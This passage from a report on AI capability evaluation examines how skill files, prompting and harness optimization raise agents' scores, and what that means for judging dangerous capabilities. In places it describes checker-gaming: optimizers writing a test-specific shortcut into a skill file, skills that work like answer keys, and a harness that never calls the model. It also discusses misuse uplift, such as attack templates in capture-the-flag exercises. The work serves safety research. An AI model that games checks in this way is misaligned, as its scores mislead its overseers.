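Ctx2Skill helped all four models, though GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna gained less than two points. GPT-6-Luna used files that Grok 4.7 had produced. The method used 2.4 to 3.1 million tokens per task, roughly 100 times as many as answering directly. That is a lot for a document that serves a single request, as in this test, but it would be very little per use for a published skill with thousands of users.

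Without such help, the newer models scored no better than their predecessors. The best of ten models had solved 19.3% of CL-bench Life when the test came out in April 2026. Qi and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or Google, so stronger models may score higher. Here, as in Zhong and colleagues' work on CL-bench, the improvement came from changing how the model approached the text.

Some of that improvement can come from QERA's six general rules for answering, such as reading later corrections, including every item that qualifies and showing the figures behind a total. These rules alone raised GPT-6-Luna's score from 12.1% to 17.0%, slightly above its score with the full method, and added only about 3,000 tokens per task. A user could put them in an instruction file. The rules contain no information about specific tasks, so the plain-prompt test had understated GPT-6-Luna's existing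 ability.

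## How much skill packages raise test scores

A skill can raise an agent's score only if the agent opens it, follows it and needs something it contains. Researchers measure the combined effect by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without skills. SkillsBench, the source of the flood-risk task, is the most detailed of these comparisons. It shows large average gains that are very uneven.

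### The SkillsBench comparison

Li and colleagues chose the benchmark's 87 tasks, which cover eight domains, from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. A specialist without AI would need an estimated one to four hours for 53 of the tasks, longer for 28 and under an hour for six. Each task comes with data, a reference solution, one or more skills and a program that checks the agent's output.

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted each of the 87 tasks three times without skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs. The instructions were the same in both conditions and never mentioned any skill. An agent with skills installed had to find and open them itself, and its run counted even if it opened none.

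Contributors had to supply skills that apply to a whole class of problems, because a skill that contained the answer would make the comparison worthless. An automated check rejected any skill that included a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact commands, and maintainers then reviewed each task by hand.

Among the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found skills that gave the exact file format or mathematical property that the checking program tested for. A specialist might also need this information, but some of the gain may come from satisfying the checker rather than doing the work better.

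The choice of tasks and skills also made a large gain more likely. Maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they accepted only skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 on that scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. The results therefore show how much good skills help on tasks where skills make a difference.

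### Average and normalized gains

With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

Percentage points are awkward for comparing systems with different starting points, since a system that already passes 90% of tasks can gain at most 10. Li and colleagues therefore also report normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves:

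g = (with − without) / (1 − without)

GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness went from 51.5% to 67.3%, so

g = (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.158 / 0.485 ≈ 0.326

In other words, skills eliminated about a third of its failures. The table shows nine of the 18 combinations.

| System | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 32.6% |
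| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | 37.0% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | 31.9% |
| Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 | 38.7% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 | 38.1% |
| Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 | 15.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 | 20.5% |
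| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | 4.9% |
| Mean of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | +16.6 | 25.5% |

A model's rank without skills is a poor guide to its rank with them. Opus 4.8 scored almost 10 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI without skills, but almost 7 points lower with them. Gains also varied by harness. Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same in Claude Code and OpenHands without skills, but skills raised its score by 7 points more in Claude Code.

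The averages include many runs in which the agent never opened the skill and so could not benefit from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a task's skill in only 54% of its runs. It passed 68.7% of those runs and about 34% of the rest, and the second figure is almost exactly its score when no skills were provided. It may have opened skills more often on tasks it could solve anyway, so the difference may overstate how much they helped.

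Results also vary with who runs the test. The testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark of Li and colleagues on a larger and newer set of models. In its runs, skills raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in OpenHands by 21.2 points, compared with 13.6 points in the original runs. The highest score with skills in Vals AI's runs, as of November 19, 2026, was 69.8%, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so even with good skills, current agents still fail a substantial share of the tasks.

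### Where skills helped most

| Domain | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | +28.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 23.3% | 47.4% | +24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | +18.9 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | +15.7 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | +14.2 | 9 |
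| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | +12.6 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | +11.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | +9.7 | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to training data, which contains a lot of ordinary programming but much less about specialized work such as processing scientific signals. Instructions therefore add more on specialized tasks.

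The average gain in cybersecurity comes entirely from two of the seven tasks, both defensive. Skills raised the pass rate by 81.5 points on an intrusion detection task and by 59.3 points on an audit of software dependencies. Those two gains alone would raise the seven-task average by 20.1 points, which is more than the reported figure, so the other five tasks must have lost 1.7 points on average.

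Across all domains, the ten most improved tasks gained an average of 67.0 percentage points. The largest gain, from 1.9% to 94.4%, came on a task about prefix caching, a way for a language model to reuse earlier computation. Four of the ten tasks had a pass rate of zero without skills, across three runs for each of 18 combinations. With skills, agents passed between 30 and 44 of the 54 runs on each of these four tasks.

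One of the four tasks is to analyze hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Without the skill, agents either failed to find the right filings or misread the tables. The skill explained how to query the SEC's database, how the holdings form is laid out and how to compare one quarter with another. Agents with the skill passed 68.5% of their runs.

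If the 54 failed runs on such a task had been independent, they would have shown with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 5.4%. As with the flood-risk task, that limit would have applied only to agents without the skills, and more runs without them would not have shown how much the skills add.

### When skills get in the way

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance. After reading the logs, Li and colleagues proposed three causes. Some skills called for a complicated method where a simple one would do, some replaced a better strategy the agent would otherwise have used, and some required software that the agent couldn't debug.

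*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a rerun of the 87 tasks by another team using three models in each of three harnesses, provides a more convincing case. On a task about scheduling exams, the skills favour integer programming, an exact but demanding method of optimization. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, in one case by switching to a simpler method after its solver process ended early.

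Skills raised the average score in all nine configurations that Cheng and colleagues tested, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. The true number of tasks with mixed effects is probably smaller, because with only three runs per condition, chance alone would produce many such results.

A task's difficulty may also matter. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), reports that skills written by experts raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on hard tasks by 3.9 points, from 17.7%, but lowered it by almost 3 points on easy and medium ones. These differences are small, but they fit the explanation that a detailed procedure helps an agent more when it would otherwise fail.

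### Number and length of skills

In SkillsBench, tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Gains were also smaller with longer instructions. The quarter of tasks with the shortest instructions gained 19.0 points and the next quarter gained 21.5. Tasks with longer instructions gained 14.5, and the five tasks with the longest gained 0.7.

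These comparisons are between different tasks, so differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the skills constant on 41 tasks and changing only the instructions for combining them. Dividing the work into stages, or specifying which intermediate results each step needs, worked better than giving only the order in which to use the skills. On tasks with five or six skills, specifying the intermediate results scored 3 to 12 points higher than stages alone. Large bundles therefore seem to do poorly partly because agents coordinate the skills badly, much as they did with the conflicting pairs that Razmara and colleagues tested.

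Evaluators who install every available document may underestimate what a system can do, because a few well-chosen pages could produce a higher score.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

If a model could write a good skill for itself, evaluators could measure how much skills would help it without collecting any from outside. Li and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They gave one agent the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, and told it to write instructions but not to solve the task directly. A new agent then attempted the task with only those instructions installed.

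The agents did worse than with no skills. The pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. The benchmark's own skills had raised the pass rates of the same three agents by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

These runs are weak evidence that a model can't write down knowledge it lacks, though that may be true. In ten of the twelve logs that Li and colleagues examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skill. Bad advice can't have caused those failures, so the set-up may account for much of the deficit. In Claude Code, the writing stage sometimes took up so much of the run that the second agent produced nothing.

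Some of the self-written skills were harmful when agents did use them. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ten days after the runs, the maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, which shows how much a single score can depend on the checker. The most successful self-written skill listed the exact components and labels the checker would inspect, so it was closer to an answer key than reusable instructions.

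Ctx2Skill, described earlier, did produce helpful skills, but it worked from a document and tested successive drafts. Models may be much better at turning reference material into a procedure than at writing one from memory. If so, an evaluator who relies on skills the model writes from memory will miss most of what outside material can add.

### Ordinary published skills

Most users choose from skills that other people have published. To compare these with the skills in SkillsBench, Cheng and colleagues took the 23 tasks that come with a single skill and searched 37,596 published skills for alternatives. A language model picked the five most relevant for each task and ranked them.

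In a second ranking, a model divided each task into basic operations and scored how well each skill supported each operation: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none and −1 for advice that conflicted with the task. The skill with the highest average score ranked first.

| System | No skill | SkillsBench's skill | Most relevant published skill | First choice by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
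| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

The most relevant published skill provided less than half of the benchmark skill's gain for GPT-5.5 and almost three-quarters of it for DeepSeek, but it made Qwen slightly worse. In a task that involved cleaning up medical laboratory data, the skill that looked most relevant could convert units only if the agent already knew which units the data used. Another skill also covered incomplete records and implausible values and rose to first place in the second ranking.

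Choosing by operations nearly closed the gap with the benchmark's skills. The improvement was only three or four extra successes in 69 runs for each system, so it needs replication, but it suggests that someone who chooses carefully from public material could get close to the gains from the benchmark's skills.

A skill's popularity is a less reliable guide to whether it raises scores. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 widely downloaded skills on 677 tasks that involved making slides, posters, charts, reports and websites. Language models and automated checks rated the results from 1 to 5. Slides made without a skill averaged 4.04, and only three of the six slide skills beat that, the best scoring 4.27. Only one of the four poster skills scored higher than using no skill.

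Agents' failure to open the skills can't explain much of this. They opened an installed skill in only about 48% of sampled runs, but that rose to 94% when the instructions told them to use it, and Ying and colleagues compared quality under those instructions. Runs with skills also typically used three to five times as many tokens, though in SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 in OpenHands used only about 6% more with skills.

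### Finishing a task and following the house style

An agent can score higher without being able to do anything new. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) separated improvement in achieving a goal from improvement in following the method a skill prescribes. Their software generates realistic tasks from a skill and writes separate scoring criteria for each kind of improvement. The researchers work at Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills.

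The evaluation covered about 500 skills and 1,000 tasks, with 19 combinations of model and harness. The overall score, an average of the scores for following instructions and achieving the goal, rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points. Across the 19 combinations, scores for following instructions rose by an average of 25 points, while scores for achieving the goal rose by only 5.5.

Much of the first increase was unavoidable. For example, one skill tells agents to use a newer command, "hf", instead of "huggingface-cli". An agent without the skill was not told of this preference but still lost points for using the old command. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison inherently favours the runs with skills.

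For dangerous tasks, achieving the goal is usually what matters. The 5.5-point gain is not a good estimate of how much skills help with that either, because most models scored at least 85% for achieving the goal without a skill. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 89.8% to 97.0%, a normalized gain of 71%. These tasks were too easy to show whether a skill can turn consistent failure into success, as skills did on several SkillsBench tasks.

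### Choosing from an installed library

In SkillsBench, the agent had to notice the right skills, but someone had already picked them out. Choosing from a large library is harder. *Demystifying Agent Skills* reports results for a small search model that matched tasks to skill descriptions. Its first choice was correct 70.5% of the time with five similar skills and 53.4% with 100. When the alternatives were random, it was correct 84.1% of the time with 100 skills. The near-duplicates common in public collections are therefore a bigger obstacle than size alone.

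*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure how much having to choose a skill lowers a model's score. Every model attempts each task without a skill, with a skill that a person has chosen, and with a whole library installed. Subtracting the second score from the third gives this effect. The design also compares runs with and without memory of earlier successes, because an agent's own notes could supply the same procedure as a skill.

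The version published in November 2026 has no results. Dong and colleagues plan 3,168 runs with 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four harnesses. There are currently only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology. They plan to calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks, but four tasks allow only 35 distinct resamples. The first results will be useful for comparing harnesses on those tasks but much less useful for estimating a general effect.

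### A negative result in security exercises

The most direct evidence about a potentially dangerous skill comes from capture-the-flag exercises. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 challenges in areas such as breaking into websites and exploiting memory errors. The agent always had the same security tools, but the amount of written guidance varied across four levels. The agent attempted each challenge three times at each level, for 180 runs in total.

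| Guidance | Tokens | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Everything combined | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The spread is 8.9 points, and a test for any difference among the four conditions gave p = 0.71. If guidance had no effect, differences at least this large would appear 71% of the time.

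That does not show that guidance had no effect. The difference between the first and last conditions is d = 39/45 − 35/45 = 0.089. Its standard error is

SE = √[(0.778 × 0.222)/45 + (0.867 × 0.133)/45] ≈ 0.080

The 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 × SE, runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points. It includes both zero and SkillsBench's gains of 16.6 points on average and 18.9 in cybersecurity. The interval is approximate because the formula treats all 45 runs as independent, although each challenge accounts for three of them. The experiment would have needed roughly 290 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.9 points.

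Another problem is the high starting score, which left room for a gain of at most 22.2 points. The score rose 8.9 points with the full guidance, a normalized gain of 0.089 / 0.222 = 40%, which is higher than for any of the 18 combinations in SkillsBench. This gain depends on only four extra successes, so it is not evidence of a large effect. But there were six failures with the full guidance instead of ten, so it is hard to call the result a failure of skills.

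Chacko and colleagues suggest that precise feedback from tools can replace written procedures. When the agent scans a network or inspects a program's memory, the tool quickly returns structured data that shows whether the last step worked. The agent can use that data to correct mistakes without a manual. They predict that skills would help more if the same tools returned unstructured text.

That prediction was untested when it was proposed. SkillsBench mildly supports it, because software engineering, where compilers and tests give quick feedback, had one of the smallest gains. But models also have plenty of programming in their training data, which would also keep the gain small. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting score could also explain their result.

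Even if they are right, the experiment does little to support testing the bare model, because the agent had specialist tools for analysing programs and scanning networks in all four conditions. These tools were connected through the same protocol that plug-ins use. If good tools can replace written guidance, the 77.8% result already included part of what the guidance would have added.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

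These experiments show that a few pages of instructions can take a model from almost always failing a task to often succeeding, with no change to the model. This mechanism does not depend on the task being harmless. Low scores without skills therefore do not show that a model is unable to do a dangerous task, unless there is a specific reason why instructions would not help with it.

The size of the effect is much harder to generalize. Adding SkillsBench's average gain of 16.6 points to a score of zero would have badly underestimated results on the four tasks that rose to between 56% and 81%, and overestimated results on others that agents still could not solve. The average also describes a typical task, but a person planning an attack needs only one skill that works and can keep looking for it.

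Gains may be larger on some dangerous tasks, because skills helped most in specialized fields that training data covers thinly, and developers may deliberately keep dangerous material out of training. Large gains may also extend to physical work. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), a test of agents on physical tasks, skills added 52 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate, 20 to Claude Opus 5's and 19 to Kimi K3's. Some of those skills gave agents ways to act or perceive as well as written guidance.

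Other differences would make the gains smaller. SkillsBench's contributors could test their instructions with a program that immediately showed whether they worked. Someone writing instructions for a biological weapon would have no such program and might never learn which step was wrong. A model may also refuse to follow the instructions, and some laboratory techniques depend on hands-on experience that is hard to put into words.

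## Gains from prompting and agent software without retraining

Skills are only one way to raise a model's scores without changing its weights. Users can also reword the prompt, show the model solved examples, let it try several times, connect it to tools, or run it in a harness that plans the work and checks the results. An evaluator can try most of these methods without finding a subject expert. Even so, two settings in the harness can cause a test to miss most of what a model can do.

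### Prompts, attempts and tools

Chain-of-thought prompting leads the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps with multi-step problems because each step becomes part of the context for the next. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model the method and the answer format the user wants.

Making more attempts is an even simpler way to raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

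Repeated attempts at a task are not independent, because a model fails some tasks every time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Single attempts passed 67.6% of the time on average. With five attempts, and the task's own tests to pick out a success, the pass rate was 82.0%, far below the 99.6% expected if attempts were independent. In a separate set of runs, the models had to pick the best attempt themselves, and the score rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%. Extra attempts therefore help most when the user can recognize a success, as a person trying to break into a computer usually can.

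Tools let a model hand over steps it does badly, such as long arithmetic. A harness can also divide a job into parts, keep notes, run tests on code and return any errors to the model. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Harness* that published pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench ranged from 58.0% to 81.8% depending on the harness, though they could not reproduce the top score from public code.

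### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of how much such techniques add in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted gains on different tests into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because a five-point gain in mathematics may represent a very different improvement from a five-point gain in reading.

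Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model scores p* with some technique. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then

CEG = C′ / C

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored higher with solved examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size, and the larger model used about 26 times as much (175 / 6.7). Because the smaller model scored higher, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from few-shot prompting was more than 26. On a test of physical common sense, it was only about 2.

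| Technique | Comparison | CEG | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | GPT-3 6.7B beat 175B on SuperGLUE | > 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | PaLM 62B beat 540B on two sets of maths problems | about 9 | None | up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores many solutions | GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming | > 10 | None | about 80 times |
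| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | GPT-3 6B beat 175B on maths problems | > 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer, with a calculator, search engine and other tools | A 6.7B model beat GPT-3 175B on facts and maths | > 20 | 0.1% | No increase |

The fourth column gives fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute, so the last two techniques do change some weights, though with little compute. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a CEG above 5. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, so they concluded that far more people could improve a finished model than could train a better one.

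### Weaknesses of the measure

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had only two models to compare. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with an estimated ten times the training compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler agent, so if every 15 points requires ten times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. If the gap between the two models had been 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90.

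The comparison model may also be a poor one, because Google trained the largest PaLM model on too little data for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have been harder to beat, so the figure of 9 for chain of thought is probably too high. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains with data from later models. Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their technique does well. If extra training barely improves performance on a test, almost any technique will have a very large CEG there.

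For add-ons, the most serious problem is that C′ may not exist. No amount of training lets a model browse the web without a browser, and Davidson and colleagues consider the measure meaningless in such cases. The same is true of a skill that contains a company's unpublished procedure, since more training on public text would not supply it. Studies of agents in 2026 have mostly compared the same model's scores directly across different setups.

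### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score depended on the adapted setup.

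The organization behind the test describes both setups in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Neither gives the model any hints about the games. ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra in both, at several levels of reasoning effort:

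| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator using the standard harness at low effort would have measured less than a fifth of what the model could do. Spending more would not have fixed this, because the standard runs cost more than the adapted ones at every effort level.

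OpenAI had found the cause in July 2026, while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, unlike the official test.

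ARC Prize has good reason to keep its standard harness, which lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. But arguing that a model can't do something requires a test designed to find out what it can do. Even the developer's recommended settings may not give the highest score. Strands Agents, which makes open-source agent software, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. That is a vendor's result and may not cover the same games, but Wang and colleagues mention another outside harness, VISTA, with reported perfect scores for Opus 5 on all 25 public games.

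### Software that improves the setup

People built those harnesses largely by hand. Software can now do much of this work, and the methods differ in how much of the harness they can change. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) contrasts DSPy, which optimizes prompts and leaves the surrounding program unchanged, with ADAS, which searches over whole agent designs written as code.

Meta-Harness, built by Lee and colleagues, also rewrites code. It starts with a few existing harnesses and runs each on practice tasks. It saves the code, the scores and a full record of each run in a folder. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, searches the folder for the reasons runs failed and writes new harnesses, which the system tests and saves to the same folder. The whole process typically covers about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

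Lee and colleagues used it to improve how the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B classifies text, for example when choosing the criminal charge that fits a case description. They gave the model labelled examples to learn from, then tested it on new ones.

| Setup | Accuracy | Added context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 27.4% | 0 |
| All examples in the prompt | 40.8% | 12,300 |
| ACE, a set of notes that the model keeps revising | 40.9% | 50,800 |
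| Best harness from Meta-Harness | 48.6% | 11,400 |

ACE works much like an instruction file that is rewritten after each lesson. In this comparison, it did no better than pasting in all the examples, and it used four times as much context. Detailed records improved the search. The median harness the coding agent wrote reached 34.6% on the practice tasks when the agent could see only past code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read what had happened in each run.

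The method also improved retrieval from a knowledge base. Lee and colleagues gave models access to more than 500,000 solved mathematics problems and used Meta-Harness to design the search procedure. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, five models gained an average of 4.7 points, although four of them had not been used in designing the procedure. An ordinary keyword search of the same collection added 3.4 points, so most of the gain came from access to the solved problems.

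### Gains that do not carry over

An optimizer can raise a score by learning the quirks of a test. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided each gain ΔS into three parts:

ΔS = O + T + G

O is how much the score drops when shortcuts that work only on that test are removed. T is how much the original harness gains from the same amount of extra computation, for example by making several attempts and taking a vote. G is the remainder, and it is an upper limit on real improvement because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. In one case, a small Qwen model gained 27.1 points on software repairs, of which about 6 came from shortcuts, about 6 came from extra computation, and about 15 were the remainder.

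Across 21 settings with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. One mathematics test often included the option "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven", and that option was always right in the practice questions. All three optimizers found this pattern. One of them, SkillOpt, revises a skill file and wrote the pattern into it as a default rule. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 48.6 points on this test, and Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to the shortcut.

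Wang and colleagues found no lasting gain on Terminal-Bench either. They let an optimizer called AHE revise a harness using 45 tasks, chose the best version on ten more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revision.

Other optimizers have done better on new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) rejects any edit that would help only with particular tasks. It raised the score on 500 tasks from 51.8% to 61.0%, while AHE reached 55.5%. On the 450 tasks the optimizer had not seen, it scored 60.4%. *Raven* (2026) reports gains of up to 15.4 points on unseen tasks, with improvements in all seven benchmarks tried with one fixed Qwen model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness revised on three tasks helped with similar tasks and with a different model, but did not clearly help with unrelated kinds of work.

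Poor transfer matters a lot to a company that wants a generally better agent, but it matters less for misuse, because a person with one harmful goal needs a setup to work only once. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case on ARC-AGI-3 by letting agents revise their own harness while playing a single game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed harness, 59.3% when it could revise its memory, and 77.5% when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%, and on one game from 11.8% to 100%. Agents in SkillsBench did worse with skills they had written themselves, but they wrote those skills before attempting the task, whereas agents playing the games could see immediately whether an idea worked.

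Ding and colleagues also found a case in which Opus 4.8 wrote a harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter model that had to carry out household chores in a text-based simulation. The finished harness solved every practice task with 503 lines of fixed rules and never called the small model. This was pure overfitting for their purposes, but for a safety case it is an extreme example of a system whose capability lies entirely in its software.

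### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Developers can train a model to do what users once had to prompt for. Many current models reason at length without being asked, so chain-of-thought prompting helps them less. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) reports a similar change in a model trained to answer questions about images. During training, the advantage of having tools peaked at 6.4 percentage points and then fell to 3.6 while the model's overall score kept rising, probably because the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself.

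Ding and colleagues' results on software repair fit this pattern. Meta-Harness added 27.1 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters but only 8.3 for a newer one with 27 billion. SkillOpt added 10.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one.

In other results, however, stronger models gained more. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from chain-of-thought prompting and tools, because small models could not use them well. Similarly, a harness with more options is of little use to a model that chooses badly among them. On Terminal-Bench 2, switching from Claude Code to a harness called Terminus-KIRA added 16.7 points for Opus 4.6 but only 6.2 for the weaker Haiku 4.5.

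Much of the conflict probably comes from how hard each test is for the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a harness can add little on Terminal-Bench because current models already solve most of its tasks with a basic command line, and the remaining failures may reflect limits of the models themselves. The ARC-AGI-3 games were unfamiliar and long, and memory and tools made a large difference. On the public games, the gap between OpenAI's preferred setup and the standard one was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The drop from 37 to 30 is weak evidence that harnesses matter less, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the better setup and could not go higher.

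A technique can therefore stop helping on one test while similar techniques still add a lot on a harder one. Arguments that a model lacks a capability concern tasks it mostly fails, and good scores on easier tests don't show that the setup around the model has stopped mattering for those tasks.

### What a later user might find

An evaluator tests a model in a limited set of setups and reports the highest success rate. After release, users try other setups. The best result across all of these setups must be at least as high as the evaluator's, so the evaluator's score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Davidson and colleagues drew the same conclusion and advised evaluators to use the best available techniques. They advised developers to add a safety buffer by starting protective measures below the level of capability the developers consider dangerous, as some company frameworks now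 do.

Evaluators have some advantages over users. They may be able to fine-tune the model, test a version that does not refuse, and ask the developer which settings work best. But users have more time and may later have a stronger model to help them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 points on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs when it used a harness it had built for itself, and gained more with harnesses built by stronger models.

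Users need a way to tell whether a change has helped. When Wang and colleagues withheld the tests on Terminal-Bench, so that the optimizer had to rely on the model's own judgement, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Gains after release are therefore more likely for breaking into computers, where success is easier to check, than for laboratory work.

Evaluators can run the same kind of search before release. If a model scores near zero with several dozen varied harnesses, including some written by the strongest available model, that is much better evidence of inability than one failed setup. The search would still miss gains from information that none of the harnesses contained.

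## Documents that restore knowledge removed from a model

Some developers try to make a model safer by preventing it from learning certain things or by making it forget them. A failed test is stronger evidence that the model can't do a dangerous task when the developer has done this, because it explains why the model failed. But a user can give the model a document containing the missing facts.

### Filtering and unlearning

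Data filtering removes documents on a topic before training, so the model never learns from them. Training data contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to sort them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched each document for terms typical of a set of sensitive biology papers. Their stricter filter discarded documents with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version passed some of those documents to a small classifier that judged their content. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute. Data filtering has also been the usual safeguard for models trained on genetic and protein sequences, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

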